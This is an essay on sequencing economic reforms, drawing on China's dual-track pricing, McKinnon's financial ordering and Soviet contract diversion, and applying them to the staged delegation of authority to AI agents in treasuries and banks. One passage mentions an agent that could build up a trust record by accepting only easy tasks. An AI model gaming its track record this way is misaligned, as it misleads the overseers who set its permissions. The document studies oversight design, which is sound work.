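China's farm reform is the standard example. More than three-quarters of the population worked in farming when the government began leasing the communes' land to households. McKinnon reports in *Gradual Versus Rapid Liberalization in Socialist Economies* that farm output rose by 8–10% a year between 1979 and 1983. The state also paid farmers much more for the grain they had to sell to it. A large majority of the population had therefore gained before the government tried any difficult reforms in state industry.

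This fits the theory well, but it fits several others too. Farm reform was popular, brought benefits within a year or two, and worked while the state still controlled most industrial prices. We can't tell from this case which of these advantages mattered most. Roland himself says that existing theories are too abstract for us to tell when a partial reform builds momentum and when it creates groups who block the next one.

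Early success can reduce support for further reform. Willems (2012) makes this argument in *Essays on optimal experimentation*, in a chapter written with Sweder van Wijnbergen. Suppose everyone knows that 68% of people will gain from a reform and 32% will lose by the same amount, but nobody knows who will gain. The government reforms one industry at a time, starting with the likely winners. Once 36% of the population has gained, the remaining 64% is split equally between future winners and losers, so their chance of gaining has fallen from 68% to 50%. After one more success, those remaining are more likely to lose than gain. They are still most of the population, so a majority has reason to vote against continuing, although the complete reform would benefit most people.

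Willems uses this to explain cases like Slovakia in 2006, where voters removed a reforming government even though the economy was growing at 6.3% and unemployment had almost halved in four years. Voters may have had other reasons. The effect is weaker when people are unsure how many will gain overall, because each success then makes them more hopeful about the whole reform. Willems suggests that reforming one region after another, as China did with its special economic zones, can avoid the problem under some conditions. This is probably because each region contains future losers as well as winners, so its success doesn't reduce the share of winners among the people still waiting for reform.

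The same could happen in a company, though this is an inference. If managers introduce AI agents first in the departments that will obviously benefit, people in the other departments may conclude that they will bear the losses.

### Public finances first, foreign capital last

The Stanford economist Ronald McKinnon proposed an order based on financial control, whatever its popularity. Stanford University News Service's *Soviet transition to capitalism in wrong order, economist says* summarises the steps from his 1991 book:

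1. Limit government spending and set up taxes that can pay for it.
2. Make borrowers pay, and savers receive, interest well above inflation.
3. Use a single exchange rate for all imports and exports.
4. Replace import and export quotas with tariffs, as a first move towards free trade.
5. Near the end, let people and firms move money freely in and out of the country.

Public finances come first because reform damages them. A planned economy hardly needed tax offices, since the state owned the firms and took their surpluses. McKinnon points out in *Financial Control in the Transition from Classical Socialism to a Market Economy* that when a government gives up control of its firms, it also gives up its tax base. In China, government revenue fell from 34% of national income in 1978 to 19% in 1989, and lower payments from enterprises account for the whole fall. Soviet revenue fell by about six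 points of national income between 1985 and 1989. Governments filled the gap by borrowing from state banks, which created money and pushed up prices. Some then brought back the controls they had just removed. In early 1991, for example, the Soviet Union cancelled its plan to free prices.

Foreign capital comes late because it removes a limit on the size of mistakes. McKinnon wanted newly freed firms to pay for investment mainly out of their own profits at first, and to get bank loans only some years later, against good collateral. A firm that relies on its own profits goes bankrupt soon after it starts losing money, before its losses can spread to the banks or the state. If it can borrow abroad, it can keep going for much longer and owe much more when it fails.

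Other economists had reached a similar order through different reasoning. In *The Order of Liberalization of the Current and Capital Accounts*, Edwards (1984) reviewed the arguments and found no theorem that settles the order, but a strong presumption in favour of freeing trade before capital flows.

Thailand became the best-known warning. In the early 1990s it made foreign borrowing easy for banks and finance companies before its regulators could supervise them properly, and much of the money went into property. When foreign lenders pulled out in 1997, the currency collapsed and a deep recession followed. Even so, an article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* argued in December 1998 that, for many developing countries, opening up to foreign capital was still more attractive than capital controls. Controls had often failed to stop money leaving, and foreign capital could lower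 the cost of borrowing and help growth. This supports opening eventually but does little to weaken McKinnon's point about timing.

China is the harder case for McKinnon's order because it did not put its public finances first. McKinnon cites an estimate that its full deficit may have reached 10% of national income in 1991, yet retail prices had risen by only 6–7% a year since 1978. He explains that Chinese households saved enormous sums. Farmers had rising incomes and little access to bank loans, so they built up deposits, which the state banks lent to the government and to loss-making state firms. Russia had no comparable savings, so McKinnon concluded that it needed tax reform much earlier than China did. The order therefore depends on which losses a country can absorb while it reforms.

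### Reforms that fail alone

Some of McKinnon's steps depend on others. In 1989 the Soviet government dismantled its state trading company and let enterprises trade abroad for themselves, but it kept hundreds of different exchange rates. According to the Stanford University News Service, foreign currency could cost ten times as much for one purpose as for another. A deal could therefore make money for an enterprise while wasting the country's resources. Letting enterprises trade was a sensible reform, but it needed a single exchange rate, which is the third step on McKinnon's list.

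Partly freed prices caused similar trouble. In 1990–91 scarce Soviet goods went from state factories, where prices were fixed, to buyers who could pay more. McKinnon also notes that firms can finance themselves only if they are free to set their prices and negotiate what they pay for supplies and labour. Reforms should therefore be sequenced in groups, each made up of changes that depend on one another.

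Another argument against going step by step is that the government may be unable to guarantee the later steps. *Economic reforms and political constraints* models a country where organised groups can veto reforms and the government cannot commit itself in advance, and finds that only far-reaching reform has any hope of success there, even if it is costly. A group that gives something up now in return for a benefit in step three has little reason to agree if nobody can guarantee step three. The model's purpose was to explain why several Latin American countries chose radical reform.

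Both arguments can be taken too far. Almost every reform works better alongside others, but that alone is no reason to do everything at once. China's reformed farms thrived for years while its factories remained unreformed. A reform needs to be bundled with others only if it would do harm without them.

### Orders proposed for AI

Proposals for AI mostly rank decisions by what happens when they go wrong. Sisodia sorts financial decisions by how serious and hard to undo a mistake would be, and by how well someone can check the decision without relying on the AI.

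| | Weak independent checks | Strong independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| **More serious, or harder to undo** | People decide; AI finds information and prepares scenarios | AI recommends or prepares an action; a person signs |
| **Less serious, and easier to undo** | People check what the AI produces before using it | AI acts alone within limits, with monitoring and a way to undo |

This explains why banks let AI summarise documents long before they let it trade or manage their cash. A colleague can correct a draft memo before anyone relies on it, while a trade takes effect at once. The matrix also suggests that a firm can delegate more by improving its checks, which it can often do even when it can't make a decision less important.

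The weakness of Sisodia's matrix is that its rows combine seriousness with reversibility. Overpaying a supplier by $40 may be impossible to undo but hardly matters. Moving $50 million between two of a company's own accounts matters a lot, but the company can usually move it back the same day. Neither case clearly belongs in either row. Sisodia presents the matrix as a synthesis of existing evidence, and nobody has tested whether firms that follow it do better.

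Tomašev and colleagues avoid this problem by treating criticality, reversibility and verifiability as separate properties of a task. An agent can have standing permission for routine tasks that matter little and are easy to undo. For critical tasks, it gets permission only while the task lasts, with human approval where appropriate. The same properties determine the response to failure. The system can pass a failed reversible task to another agent, but it must stop or call a person when a critical and irreversible task fails.

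Agents without an established record would have a cap on the value of each transaction, and a good record would earn them more freedom. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build up such a record by accepting only easy tasks. They also want people to delegate only tasks whose results can be verified, and to split other tasks into smaller parts. That works well for software, where each part can be tested separately, but less well for a decision like taking out a loan, which can be a mistake even if every calculation behind it is correct. This framework, too, is a design that has not been tested.

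### A rule for widening and withdrawing authority

Sisodia's matrix and Tomašev and colleagues' permissions mainly indicate where authority should start. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a rule for adjusting it continually. An organisation blends the AI's recommendation with one from a reference process that it has validated independently:

final decision = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation.

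The weight *α* measures the AI's authority. At 0 the organisation ignores the AI, and at 1 it follows the AI completely.

To choose *α*, the organisation keeps a running estimate of conditions it can't observe directly, such as whether markets are calm or under stress. It updates the probability of each condition *i* with Bayes' rule,

*b*(*i*) = *q*(*i*)*Π*(*i*) / Σ*q*(*j*)*Π*(*j*),

where *Π*(*i*) is the probability before the latest evidence and *q*(*i*) is the weight that the AI's evidence gives to that condition. The bottom line adds up the same product for every condition, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the organisation puts the chance of stress at 16% and the AI's new evidence puts 70% of its weight on stress. The updated chance is 0.7 × 0.16 divided by (0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.84), or about 31%.

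The organisation then picks the *α* that gives the highest value of

*R* − *λ*₁*S* − *λ*₂*αQ* − *λ*₃*d*² − *λ*₄*K* + *γV*.

Here *R* is the expected return, *S* the operational risk, *d* the distance between the final decision and the reference recommendation, and *K* the cost of human intervention. *V* is the value of being in a good position next period, which *γ* discounts. The organisation sets each *λ* according to how much it dislikes that item. *Q*, which Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, is the risk of relying on the AI under current beliefs:

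*Q* = *H*(1 + *D*)*C*.

*H* measures how uncertain the organisation is, from 0 to 1, *D* measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and *C* is the loss it expects. Suppose the organisation would lose 10 under stress and nothing in calm conditions. *Q* is then about 0.5 while the chance of stress stays at 10%, but rises to about 3.2 if that chance goes from 10% to 31% in one step. Because the formula multiplies *Q* by *α*, this rise increases the penalty on authority, and the policy shifts decisions back to the reference process.

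Oddly, the formula makes *Q* 0 when an organisation is certain of stress, because *H* is 0 when there is no uncertainty. At a settled 99% chance of stress, *Q* is only about 0.8, far below its value at 31%. The other penalties may still hold the AI back, but anyone who uses the rule should probably replace this risk measure with a different one, which Dixon says is possible.

The update also concerns the state of the market, not the quality of the AI, and it relies on evidence that the AI supplies. A separate reliability score, based on the AI's past record, is therefore needed to identify an AI that is often wrong. Dixon sensibly left the AI's authority unchanged when only its stated confidence changed.

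Dixon tested the policy in simulated markets, with 500 runs for each quality of AI. The table gives average yearly growth of the investments.

| Quality of the AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy protects well against an AI that fails, but its caution limits growth when the AI is good. With a perfect AI, the policy produces only a third of the extra growth that full delegation would bring.

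A replay of real market data is less reassuring. As Dixon improved the AI's evidence from a deliberately degraded version to its original quality, the policy increased the AI's authority from 26% to 76%, but the return per unit of risk fell from 1.54 to slightly below zero. Dixon was checking that authority responds to the quality of evidence, and it did. But the replay gives a firm no reason to expect better results from the extra authority.

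### A company treasury

An invented company shows how these ideas might work together. It pays 2,000 supplier bills a month, puts spare cash into short-term government bills and sometimes borrows from its bank. It wants to hand these three tasks to an AI agent in four steps. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real company would set its own.

| Decision | Authority at the start | Evidence needed to widen it | Reason to withdraw it |
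|---|---|---|---|
| Cash forecasts | Recommends | Smaller errors than the staff's own forecasts for a year, including tax and bonus dates | Larger errors than the staff's for two months |
| Payments | Acts after approval | 3,000 correct proposals in a row, and every planted forgery caught | One payment to a false account |
| Short-term investment | 20% weight beside the existing rule | Better results than the rule, including in replays of past crises | A cash shortage, or a sudden change in markets |
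| Borrowing | Recommends | A year of sound advice on when to use the existing credit line | Any breach of the cap or the loan terms |

Forecasts come first because they don't commit the company to anything, and errors show up in the bank balance within days. But a good forecasting record is weak evidence that an agent can handle payments safely. An agent can predict next month's bills accurately and still pay a forged one, much as forged documents fooled the AI shopkeeper in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

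The agent therefore needs a separate track record for payments. If it makes no mistakes in *n* payments, the company can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. After six weeks and 3,000 correct proposals, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. The company can then let the agent make payments of up to $5,000 to known suppliers without approval. At one error in 1,000, 2,000 payments a month would include about two wrong ones, for a loss of at most $10,000.

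To raise the limit to $50,000 without raising the possible loss, the company needs to show an error rate ten times lower, which takes 30,000 correct payments, or 15 months. Small payments shouldn't count towards this total, for the reason Tomašev and colleagues give about easy tasks. The company can instead count larger payments that the agent proposes for staff to approve, though this may take longer. The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays constant. Fraudsters are likely to try harder once they know nobody looks at payments under $5,000, so the company has to keep planting forgeries after the trial ends.

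Short-term investment comes third, although it is easier to undo than a payment. The company can normally sell a government bill the next day at little cost, while money sent to a fraudster may be gone for good. Payments still go first because they produce evidence much faster. At 20 investments a month, the company would need more than 12 years to reach 3,000 decisions. Most of those decisions would also be made in calm markets and provide little evidence about a crisis, so the company needs replays.

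Dixon's blend suits this step well. If the agent recommends investing $10 million and the existing rule recommends $4 million, giving the agent's figure a 20% weight produces an investment of $5.2 million. The company can raise or lower the weight as results come in. Blending doesn't work for payments, because sending a supplier 20% of a disputed bill wouldn't settle it, so the company has to limit the size or number of bills that the agent pays alone.

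Borrowing comes last for the same reason that McKinnon left foreign capital until late. Until the agent can borrow, its mistakes can cost no more than the cash in the accounts it controls, and a shortage soon shows up. Once it can borrow, it can cover a bad forecast with a loan, then another, and the problem may stay hidden until the credit runs out. After a year of good advice, the company might let the agent draw on the existing credit line up to a low cap, since it can repay such a loan within days. People should still decide on new long-term loans. A company that signs two a year will never have enough cases to judge the agent statistically, so the decision falls in the cell of Sisodia's matrix where mistakes are serious and checks are weak.

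The staff should keep making some forecasts and investment decisions throughout the handover. Dixon's rule can shift authority back only if the reference process still works. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest leaving some tasks to people so that they keep their skills.

### Where the principles conflict

The treasury's staff would probably most like to hand over payments, because signing 2,000 bills a month is tedious. But payments are also the hardest of the agent's routine decisions to undo. A company would therefore hand over payments first if it started with the most popular change, but only after investment if it started with the most reversible.

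Popularity is a less useful guide in a company than in Dewatripont and Roland's model. The voter in the model supports the second reform because she has learned how the first one turned out for her. The treasury's staff are relieved from the first day to be signing fewer bills, but a fraudulent payment may go unnoticed for months. Suppliers are also harmed by some of the mistakes, but they have no vote.

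The two principles also have opposite purposes. Gradualists build support to make reform hard to reverse, as *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains, while a company that starts with reversible decisions wants to be able to take them back. If an early success makes the agent popular, staff will resist losing it, even if later evidence shows that the company should withdraw the agent's authority.

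Complementarity also conflicts with reversibility. Handing over only the investment of spare cash can be risky, even though it is easy to undo. If people still decide when to pay suppliers and often change the dates, the agent may tie up money that the company needs sooner than expected. Giving the agent both decisions solves this problem, but one bad forecast can then distort payments and investments at the same time.

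One solution is to hand over the whole bundle of decisions on a small scale. The company could let an agent run payments and investments together for one small subsidiary that has its own bank account and no right to borrow. The agent could then coordinate the two, and its total losses couldn't exceed the subsidiary's cash. This resembles reforming one region at a time. The subsidiary should be an ordinary one, unlike the favoured areas where China ran most of its policy trials. This approach can't test decisions that are made only for the company as a whole, such as how much the group should borrow.

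Popularity and complementarity can also conflict. In the voter example, people accept the unpopular reform because they can't stay halfway, but a company often can. It can pay for AI forecasts that everyone likes while its staff keep scheduling payments as they always have, and it may get little from the forecasts for years without a crisis forcing it to choose. Popular first steps are therefore less likely to lead to harder ones in a company than in a planned economy.

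When the principles conflict, a company should usually give priority to reversibility and good checks, and use complementarity to decide which decisions to move together. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly put the most dangerous sectors last in their order for the whole economy. The company can still use popularity to choose between two equally safe handovers. The exception is when sharing a decision between people and AI does serious harm, as when each controls half of the same cash. The company should then move the whole bundle at once or wait until it can.

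## Can the old and the new system run side by side?

A company that is unwilling to hand over a whole bundle of decisions can keep the old arrangement for a fixed amount of business and use the new one for everything beyond that. China ran much of its economy this way from around 1980 until the early 1990s, under a system economists call the dual track.

### China's dual track

Under the dual track, a Chinese steel mill still had to deliver its planned tonnage to particular users at the state's price. It could sell anything it made beyond that to anyone at the market price. The users kept their right to the planned steel at the state's price and could buy more on the market. Similarly, farmers sold a fixed quota of grain to the state, received a fixed amount of cheap fertiliser, and did as they chose with the rest of the harvest.

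*Reform without Losers* (Lau, Qian and Roland, 2000) models this arrangement, and *How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002) explains how it works. The central claim is that an economy can get the benefits of free prices without making anyone worse off than under the plan.

China had real market prices from the start of its reform, but only for output beyond what the plan required. Eastern Europe tried two other methods. In Hungary after 1968, officials still set prices, supposedly in line with supply and demand. According to Qian, those prices came out of bargaining between bureaucrats, who often wanted to keep state firms from failing. After 1990, governments in the region freed prices all at once.

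### A worked example

Suppose the demand for steel is *P* = 20 − 0.1*Q* and the supply is *P* = 2 + 0.1*Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units. The user who values steel most would pay almost 20 for a unit, and the cheapest producer can make one for about 2. The plan requires 60 units at a price of 4.

After those 60 units, the next user would pay 14 for steel that the next producer could make for 8, so both would gain from a trade. If the state permits such trades, they continue until the two lines meet, at 90 units and a price of 11.

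A buyer gains what the steel is worth to him minus the price, and a seller gains the price minus the cost of making it. The 60 units sold under the plan are worth an average of 17 each to their buyers, who pay 4 and so gain 13 a unit, or 780 in total. The same units cost an average of 5 each to make, so sellers lose 1 a unit, or 60 in total, which the state has to cover.

| | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Total |
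|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only: 60 units at 4 | 780 | −60 | 720 |
| All prices free: 90 units at 11 | 405 | 405 | 810 |
| Dual track: 60 units at 4 and 30 at 11 | 825 | −15 | 810 |

Freeing all prices makes the economy 90 better off, but buyers lose 375 while sellers gain 465, so the buyers would have good reason to fight it. The dual track produces the same total gain and leaves each side 45 better off than under the plan.

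The planned deliveries act as compensation. Sellers receive 7 less than the market price on each of 60 units, or 420 in total. Because nobody can change that sum by producing or buying more, it doesn't distort decisions about the next unit of steel.

Lehr and Restrepo had doubts about paying displaced workers directly because a government must identify losers before it can compensate them. The dual track avoids this problem because the old plan already lists who is entitled to what. Qian points out that the officials who enforced the plan can keep doing so, and that the government needs no new information or institutions to compensate losers.

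### What the model assumes

The example assumes that the plan allocated its 60 units of steel to the users who valued them most, and ordered them from the producers with the lowest costs. Economists call these conditions efficient rationing and efficient planned supply. Real planners often met neither condition. For example, a planned user who values a unit at only 6 may use it up even though someone outside the plan would have paid 11.

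Resale can fix this. The user sells his unit for 11 after paying 4, and the steel goes to someone who values it more. A planned producer with costs of 13 can buy a unit at 11 and deliver that instead of making one. If everyone can make such trades after meeting their obligations, the dual track can be as efficient as a fully free market. Without these trades, it still improves on the plan but leaves some waste. Chinese farmers bought grain on the market to fill their state quotas, and some workers kept the housing their old employer provided while taking a job at a more efficient firm.

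Lau, Qian and Roland argue in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* that the original plan must also be feasible and that the state must keep enforcing it. If the plan promises users 70 units when the mills can make only 60, it cannot protect every user. The quota must stay fixed too. If officials raise it for any mill that sells a lot on the market, managers will learn to sell less.

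"Without losers" means that nobody does worse than under the plan, however unfair the plan was. Chinese farmers had to sell part of their crop to the state below the market price, and the dual track kept that obligation in place. Tang (2021), in *Market Formation in China from 1978*, estimates that switching straight to free farm markets in 1978 would have cut total output by 4.5% but raised rural people's welfare by 43.9%.

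Output falls in that calculation because cheap farm goods allowed urban factories to make more, and some of what they made went back into farming. This defence of the dual track differs from the one in *Reform without Losers*, where the planned price only decides who gets the money. The two models also differ on resale. When Tang adds a resale market, output in 1978 falls by 6% and rural welfare by 36%, presumably because a factory that can sell its cheap inputs has less reason to use them. Resale is therefore a good idea if the planned price only compensates people, but it may not be if that price also supports production the economy needs.

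### How the market outgrew the plan

The OECD (2005) used Chinese government figures to show how much trade took place at market prices. The rest took place at prices the state fixed or guided.

| Share of sales at market prices | 1978 | 1985 | 1991 | 1995 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer goods, such as steel and coal | 0% | 13% | 46% | 78% | 87% |
| Retail sales | 3% | 34% | 69% | 89% | 96% |
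| Farm products | 6% | 40% | 58% | 79% | 97% |

The change was gradual for more than a decade and then sped up. Wang (2002), in *A Study on China’s Process of Marketization*, dates the acceleration to 1992, when the government adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy". The government still set prices in 141 categories that year, but in only 13 after July 2001.

The market mostly grew through added output, while planned quantities stayed about the same. Qian reports that the state bought 47.8 million tons of home-grown grain in 1978 and 50.5 million in 1988, while the harvest grew from 305 million tons to 394 million. The planned share of steel fell from 52% in 1981 to 30% in 1990, though the planned tonnage hardly changed. Coal was a partial exception, because planned deliveries rose by 30% between 1981 and 1989 as the state opened new mines. Market sales of coal more than doubled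 over the same period, from 293 million tons to 628 million.

Small rural mines supplied most of the extra coal, but large state enterprises supplied most of the extra steel. The dual track therefore made room for newcomers and also gave the old producers a reason to produce more while they were still fulfilling the plan.

State employers also used a two-track system for jobs. From 1980 they hired most new staff on flexible contracts, while existing employees kept their permanent posts. The number of permanent posts rose from 74.5 million in 1978 to 83.6 million in 1994, when the state also had about 28.5 million contract workers.

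These figures confirm that the old track survived while the new one grew, but they don't show how much of China's growth the dual track caused. Tang attributes most of the growth between 1978 and 1992 to higher productivity.

### When sellers divert planned goods

A seller who has promised steel at 4 but could get 11 for it on the market is tempted to break the promise. Suppose sellers divert half the planned units to the market. The planned buyers then have to pay 11 instead of 4 for 30 units, so the reform leaves them 210 worse off. The economy as a whole is still 90 better off than under the plan, because the 210 has only moved from buyers to sellers.

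The damage is worse if the planned buyers can't pay the market price. Suppose the law forbids them to pay more than 4, and a typical half of them, who value steel at 17 on average, lose their steel. It goes to users outside the plan, none of whom values it at more than 14. The market price then settles at 9.5 and total output at 75 units, 15 more than under the plan. Yet the total gain falls from 720 to 607.5, because so much of the steel has gone to users who value it less.

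*The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) models a partial reform in which producers can sell to private firms at free prices but must sell to state firms at state prices. Inputs with low state prices then go to private firms even when state firms value them more, and total output may fall.

From 1988, the Soviet government relaxed its enforcement of the plan but kept most prices fixed. *Reversing the Soviet Economic Collapse* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) cites a complaint from the head of an oil distributor that refineries were selling to cooperatives, which resold the oil at three times the state price while official users ran short. The value of contracted deliveries that never arrived rose from about 2 billion rubles in 1988 to 17.7 billion in 1990. It reached 10 billion in the first three months of 1991 alone, partly because wholesale prices had risen.

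The share of enterprises that broke their contracts seems to have changed less. It rose from 17% in 1988 to 25% in late 1990, but it had already been 23% in 1987, before the reform. Broken contracts seem to have grown more in size than in frequency, although the yearly and quarterly figures may not be fully comparable.

Most Soviet firms relied on a single supplier for each input, so one missed delivery could stop production further along. A building site without cement could not use its bricks. The value of new capacity that builders brought into use fell from 95% of construction spending in 1987 to 86% in 1990. Economists call it disorganisation when output falls because old supply relations break before new ones have formed. Diversion was only one cause of disorganisation in the Soviet case. Firms were also hoarding materials because the ruble was losing value, and workers were missing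 work to look for scarce goods.

Shleifer and Vishny concluded that coordination requires "either a tight plan or an effective market". By late 1991 they thought nobody was left to enforce a plan, so they recommended freeing prices quickly and letting all firms compete for inputs on equal terms.

Chinese producers faced the same temptation to divert goods. In 1985 one grade of steel wire cost 610 yuan at the factory gate and between 1,500 and 1,600 on the market. The market price was about 2.5 times the factory price, a slightly higher ratio than that between black-market and state prices for cement and bricks in Moscow in December 1990. In the early 1980s Chinese producers were also diverting some farm products from the state to better-paying buyers. Many provinces responded by fixing a quota and letting prices move within limits for anything beyond it, which made the quota easier to enforce.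 The size of the price gap therefore cannot explain why the dual track held up in China and similar reforms failed in the Soviet Union. The more likely explanation is that the Chinese state could still make firms deliver.

### Middlemen and people who see the reform coming

Whoever controls the allocation can profit from the price gap, even when the planned steel reaches the right firm. In the example, an official who decides which firm gets steel at a price of 4 can sell that decision for up to 7 a unit. The Chinese government ordered an end to on-the-spot reselling, but a complete ban would also have stopped the useful trades in Lau and colleagues' model. The law therefore has to distinguish a user who sells its own allocation from an official who sells someone else's.

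Bramall accepts that the dual track may have raised output, but he traces much of China's inequality, especially in wealth, to the middlemen it enriched. He offers no figures for this. These middlemen clearly existed, but it is hard to say how much of today's inequality comes from them and how much from later changes, such as the privatisation of state firms.

Another weakness is that people may anticipate the reform. *Dual Track Liberalization* (Che and Facchini, 2004) finds that the dual track benefits everyone if nobody expects it. If people do expect it, they can profit by shifting their trades from one period to another, which may reduce efficiency or create losers. A later version, *Dual Track Reforms* (Che and Facchini, 2005), concludes that the dual track keeps its appeal only where the old system controlled both prices and quantities.

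Suppose a government caps the price of fuel but lets people buy as much as they like, then announces that it will free the price next year. Buyers will fill their tanks at the capped price, and sellers will hold back stock to sell later. Neither can do this if the government also fixes how much each buyer receives and each seller delivers. China's plan came close to fixing these quantities. Many price controls in market economies don't fix them, so a government could not simply copy the Chinese method there.

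### A guaranteed amount of human service

This evidence is about steel and grain, so applying it to AI is an inference. The nearest equivalent of the planned track would be a guaranteed number of decisions that people make on existing terms, with AI making the rest.

A bank whose loan officers decide 6,000 small-business loan applications a year could promise its existing customers that officers will still make 6,000 decisions a year, with the same fee and waiting time. AI would decide any further applications, including those for loans too small to justify an officer's time. A customer who trusts her loan officer would lose nothing, and a market trader who wants to borrow $800 might get a loan that nobody offered before.

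The arrangement depends on growth. If the bank receives only 6,000 applications a year, the guarantee leaves nothing for AI to decide. China's plan became less important because the economy grew outside it, and a human track could shrink as painlessly only where high costs or long waits have been holding demand down. That may be true of small loans, but it isn't true of a company's supplier bills. The company has the same 2,000 bills to pay each month whoever approves them, so staff lose every decision the AI takes over.

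Organisations already run old and new systems together in other ways. A firm that replaces its payroll software may run both versions for a month or two and compare the results. Both versions process the same cases, but only one set of results counts, so the firm is testing the new software without dividing authority between the two. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer, since it gives people a right to have a person review some fully automated decisions. However, it does not guarantee any particular number of human decisions and has no provision for keeping the old terms.

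#### Who would enforce it

The bank is the wrong body to enforce its own guarantee, because it could save money by breaking it. If an officer's decision costs $60 more than the AI's, the bank saves $180,000 a year by diverting half of the 6,000 cases to the AI. In China, the state made the steel mill deliver. A financial regulator could hold the bank to its guarantee, and a public auditor could do the same for a government office.

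Customers could also enforce the duty to provide an officer through their contracts, if the bank had to pay them a fixed sum for each failure. The less often customers detect failures, the larger that sum would have to be. To remove the bank's incentive to cheat, it would have to exceed $60 if customers detect every failure, and $240 if they detect only one in four.

#### What diversion would look like

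Diverted steel is fairly easy to notice because the truck doesn't arrive. Diverted attention can be invisible.

| What the bank does | What the customer notices | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its officers to wealthier clients | Longer waits | Officer hours spent on guaranteed cases |
| Has officers sign whatever the AI recommends | Nothing | Whether officers decide before they see the recommendation |
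| Makes the human option hard to find | Menus that lead to the AI | Requests for an officer, compared with earlier years |
| Moves difficult cases to the AI | Refusals on technical grounds | The mix of cases on each track |

The most serious problem is the officer who signs whatever the AI recommends, because the bank keeps its promise on paper while real authority passes to the AI. Recorded working hours would reveal this. If a proper decision takes 40 minutes, 6,000 decisions a year should take 4,000 hours. If the bank records only 1,000 hours, its officers are spending an average of ten minutes on each decision.

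Some customers won't care whether an officer or an AI decides, and the bank could offer them a lower fee to give up their officer. This is equivalent to resale in Lau and colleagues' model. The customer gets part of the saving, all of which the bank would keep if it diverted the case, and officers have more time for people who want them. The offer should apply to only one application at a time, because a borrower might not notice that she was paying too much interest, as people with weaker agents in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice that they got worse terms.

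Che and Facchini's condition matters when the bank sets the guaranteed number. Most human services are priced but not rationed, since anyone may ask for an officer. If the bank announces that next year's total will become the guarantee, it has a reason to discourage applications before the count, and customers have a reason to submit unnecessary ones. The bank can prevent both by using figures from a year that has already ended.

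The guarantee would also preserve the old system's unfairness, as China's grain quotas did. It would protect businesses that already had a loan officer, while those the officers never served would have no right to deal with a person and would have to take whatever the AI offered.

### Separate markets for AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest a different way for the old and new systems to coexist. They describe markets in which AI agents trade with one another as a "sandbox economy". They classify such economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how permeable they are, meaning how far events inside can affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect that, without deliberate action, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident.

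Their main worry about permeability is contagion. Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person has read one, so a failure could spread before anyone steps in. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that economists largely blame on automated trading. If something similar happened among agents that buy supplies and arrange loans, a permeable market would pass the losses on to ordinary businesses.

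One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents, with regulated exchange into ordinary money, perhaps under some human oversight. The barrier can only be partial, because a sealed agent economy would be of no use to anyone outside it. Tomašev and colleagues think the right degree of separation will probably differ by sector, and that riskier sectors might test agents in a sealed environment first.

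A simulation is the environment most sealed off from the real economy. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which officials and firms could try out taxes, market rules or business strategies before using them. No real supplier or borrower can lose money in a simulation. But simulated households and banks behave as their designers built them to, so a simulation can miss reactions that nobody expected.

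The dual track and the sandbox protect people from different things. The dual track gives particular people a claim on the old system, but the two tracks remain closely connected. The same mill serves both, and extra output sells at a real market price. A dual track would not protect the bank's customers from a crash, because if the AI made thousands of bad loans and the bank failed, customers would lose access to the loan officers too. A sandbox could contain some of the losses from bad loans, but it gives nobody a right to a loan officer. A regulator worried about both problems would need both arrangements.

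Both also have to withstand pressure from price gaps. Suppose an agent can buy computing time worth $2 with one unit of its own currency, while the official exchange rate values that unit at $1. Anyone who can obtain the currency officially will buy it for $1 and use or resell the computing time at a profit. Soviet refineries faced the same temptation, and hundreds of separate exchange rates caused similar waste in Soviet foreign trade. A currency barrier therefore needs an enforcer as much as a delivery quota does.

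Enforcing the barrier may be harder than enforcing the quota. A Chinese official who wanted a mill to deliver its quota had to deal only with that mill. Tomašev and colleagues stress that the barrier's permeability depends on many people's choices, with no single actor in control. Each firm gains by connecting its own agents to the outside economy, while the added risk of contagion falls mostly on others.

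*Virtual Agent Economies* also suggests that, for fairness between users, each person could receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agent would spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. The paper acknowledges that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly, and that people who have no agent, or don't want one, would need some other arrangement. That arrangement could include a guaranteed human track, though this is an inference from the Chinese case, not one of the paper's proposals.

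### When the human track should end

China closed the farm track in 1992, when it no longer mattered much because the state's buying price for farm products was close to the market price. According to Tang, the market price had been 1.8 times the state's price in 1978 and only 1.1 times in 1989.

The steel example shows why the gap matters. Closing the planned track when the planned price is 4 and the market price is 11 costs the planned buyers 7 on each of 60 units, or 420. If the planned price has already risen to 10, closing the track costs them only 60, but they have paid the other 360 as the planned price rose.

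Ending the dual track can therefore create losers even if introducing it did not. In *The Effects of Reforming the Chinese Dual-Track Price System*, Bennett, Dixon and Hu (2008) modelled two reforms, a rise in the planned price and a cut in the planned quantity. Each lowers the market price but raises the average price that people pay. If households differ and can resell goods, state employees lose and other people gain. The dual track doesn't remove this loss, but a government can compensate the losers or wait until rising incomes make the loss easier to bear.

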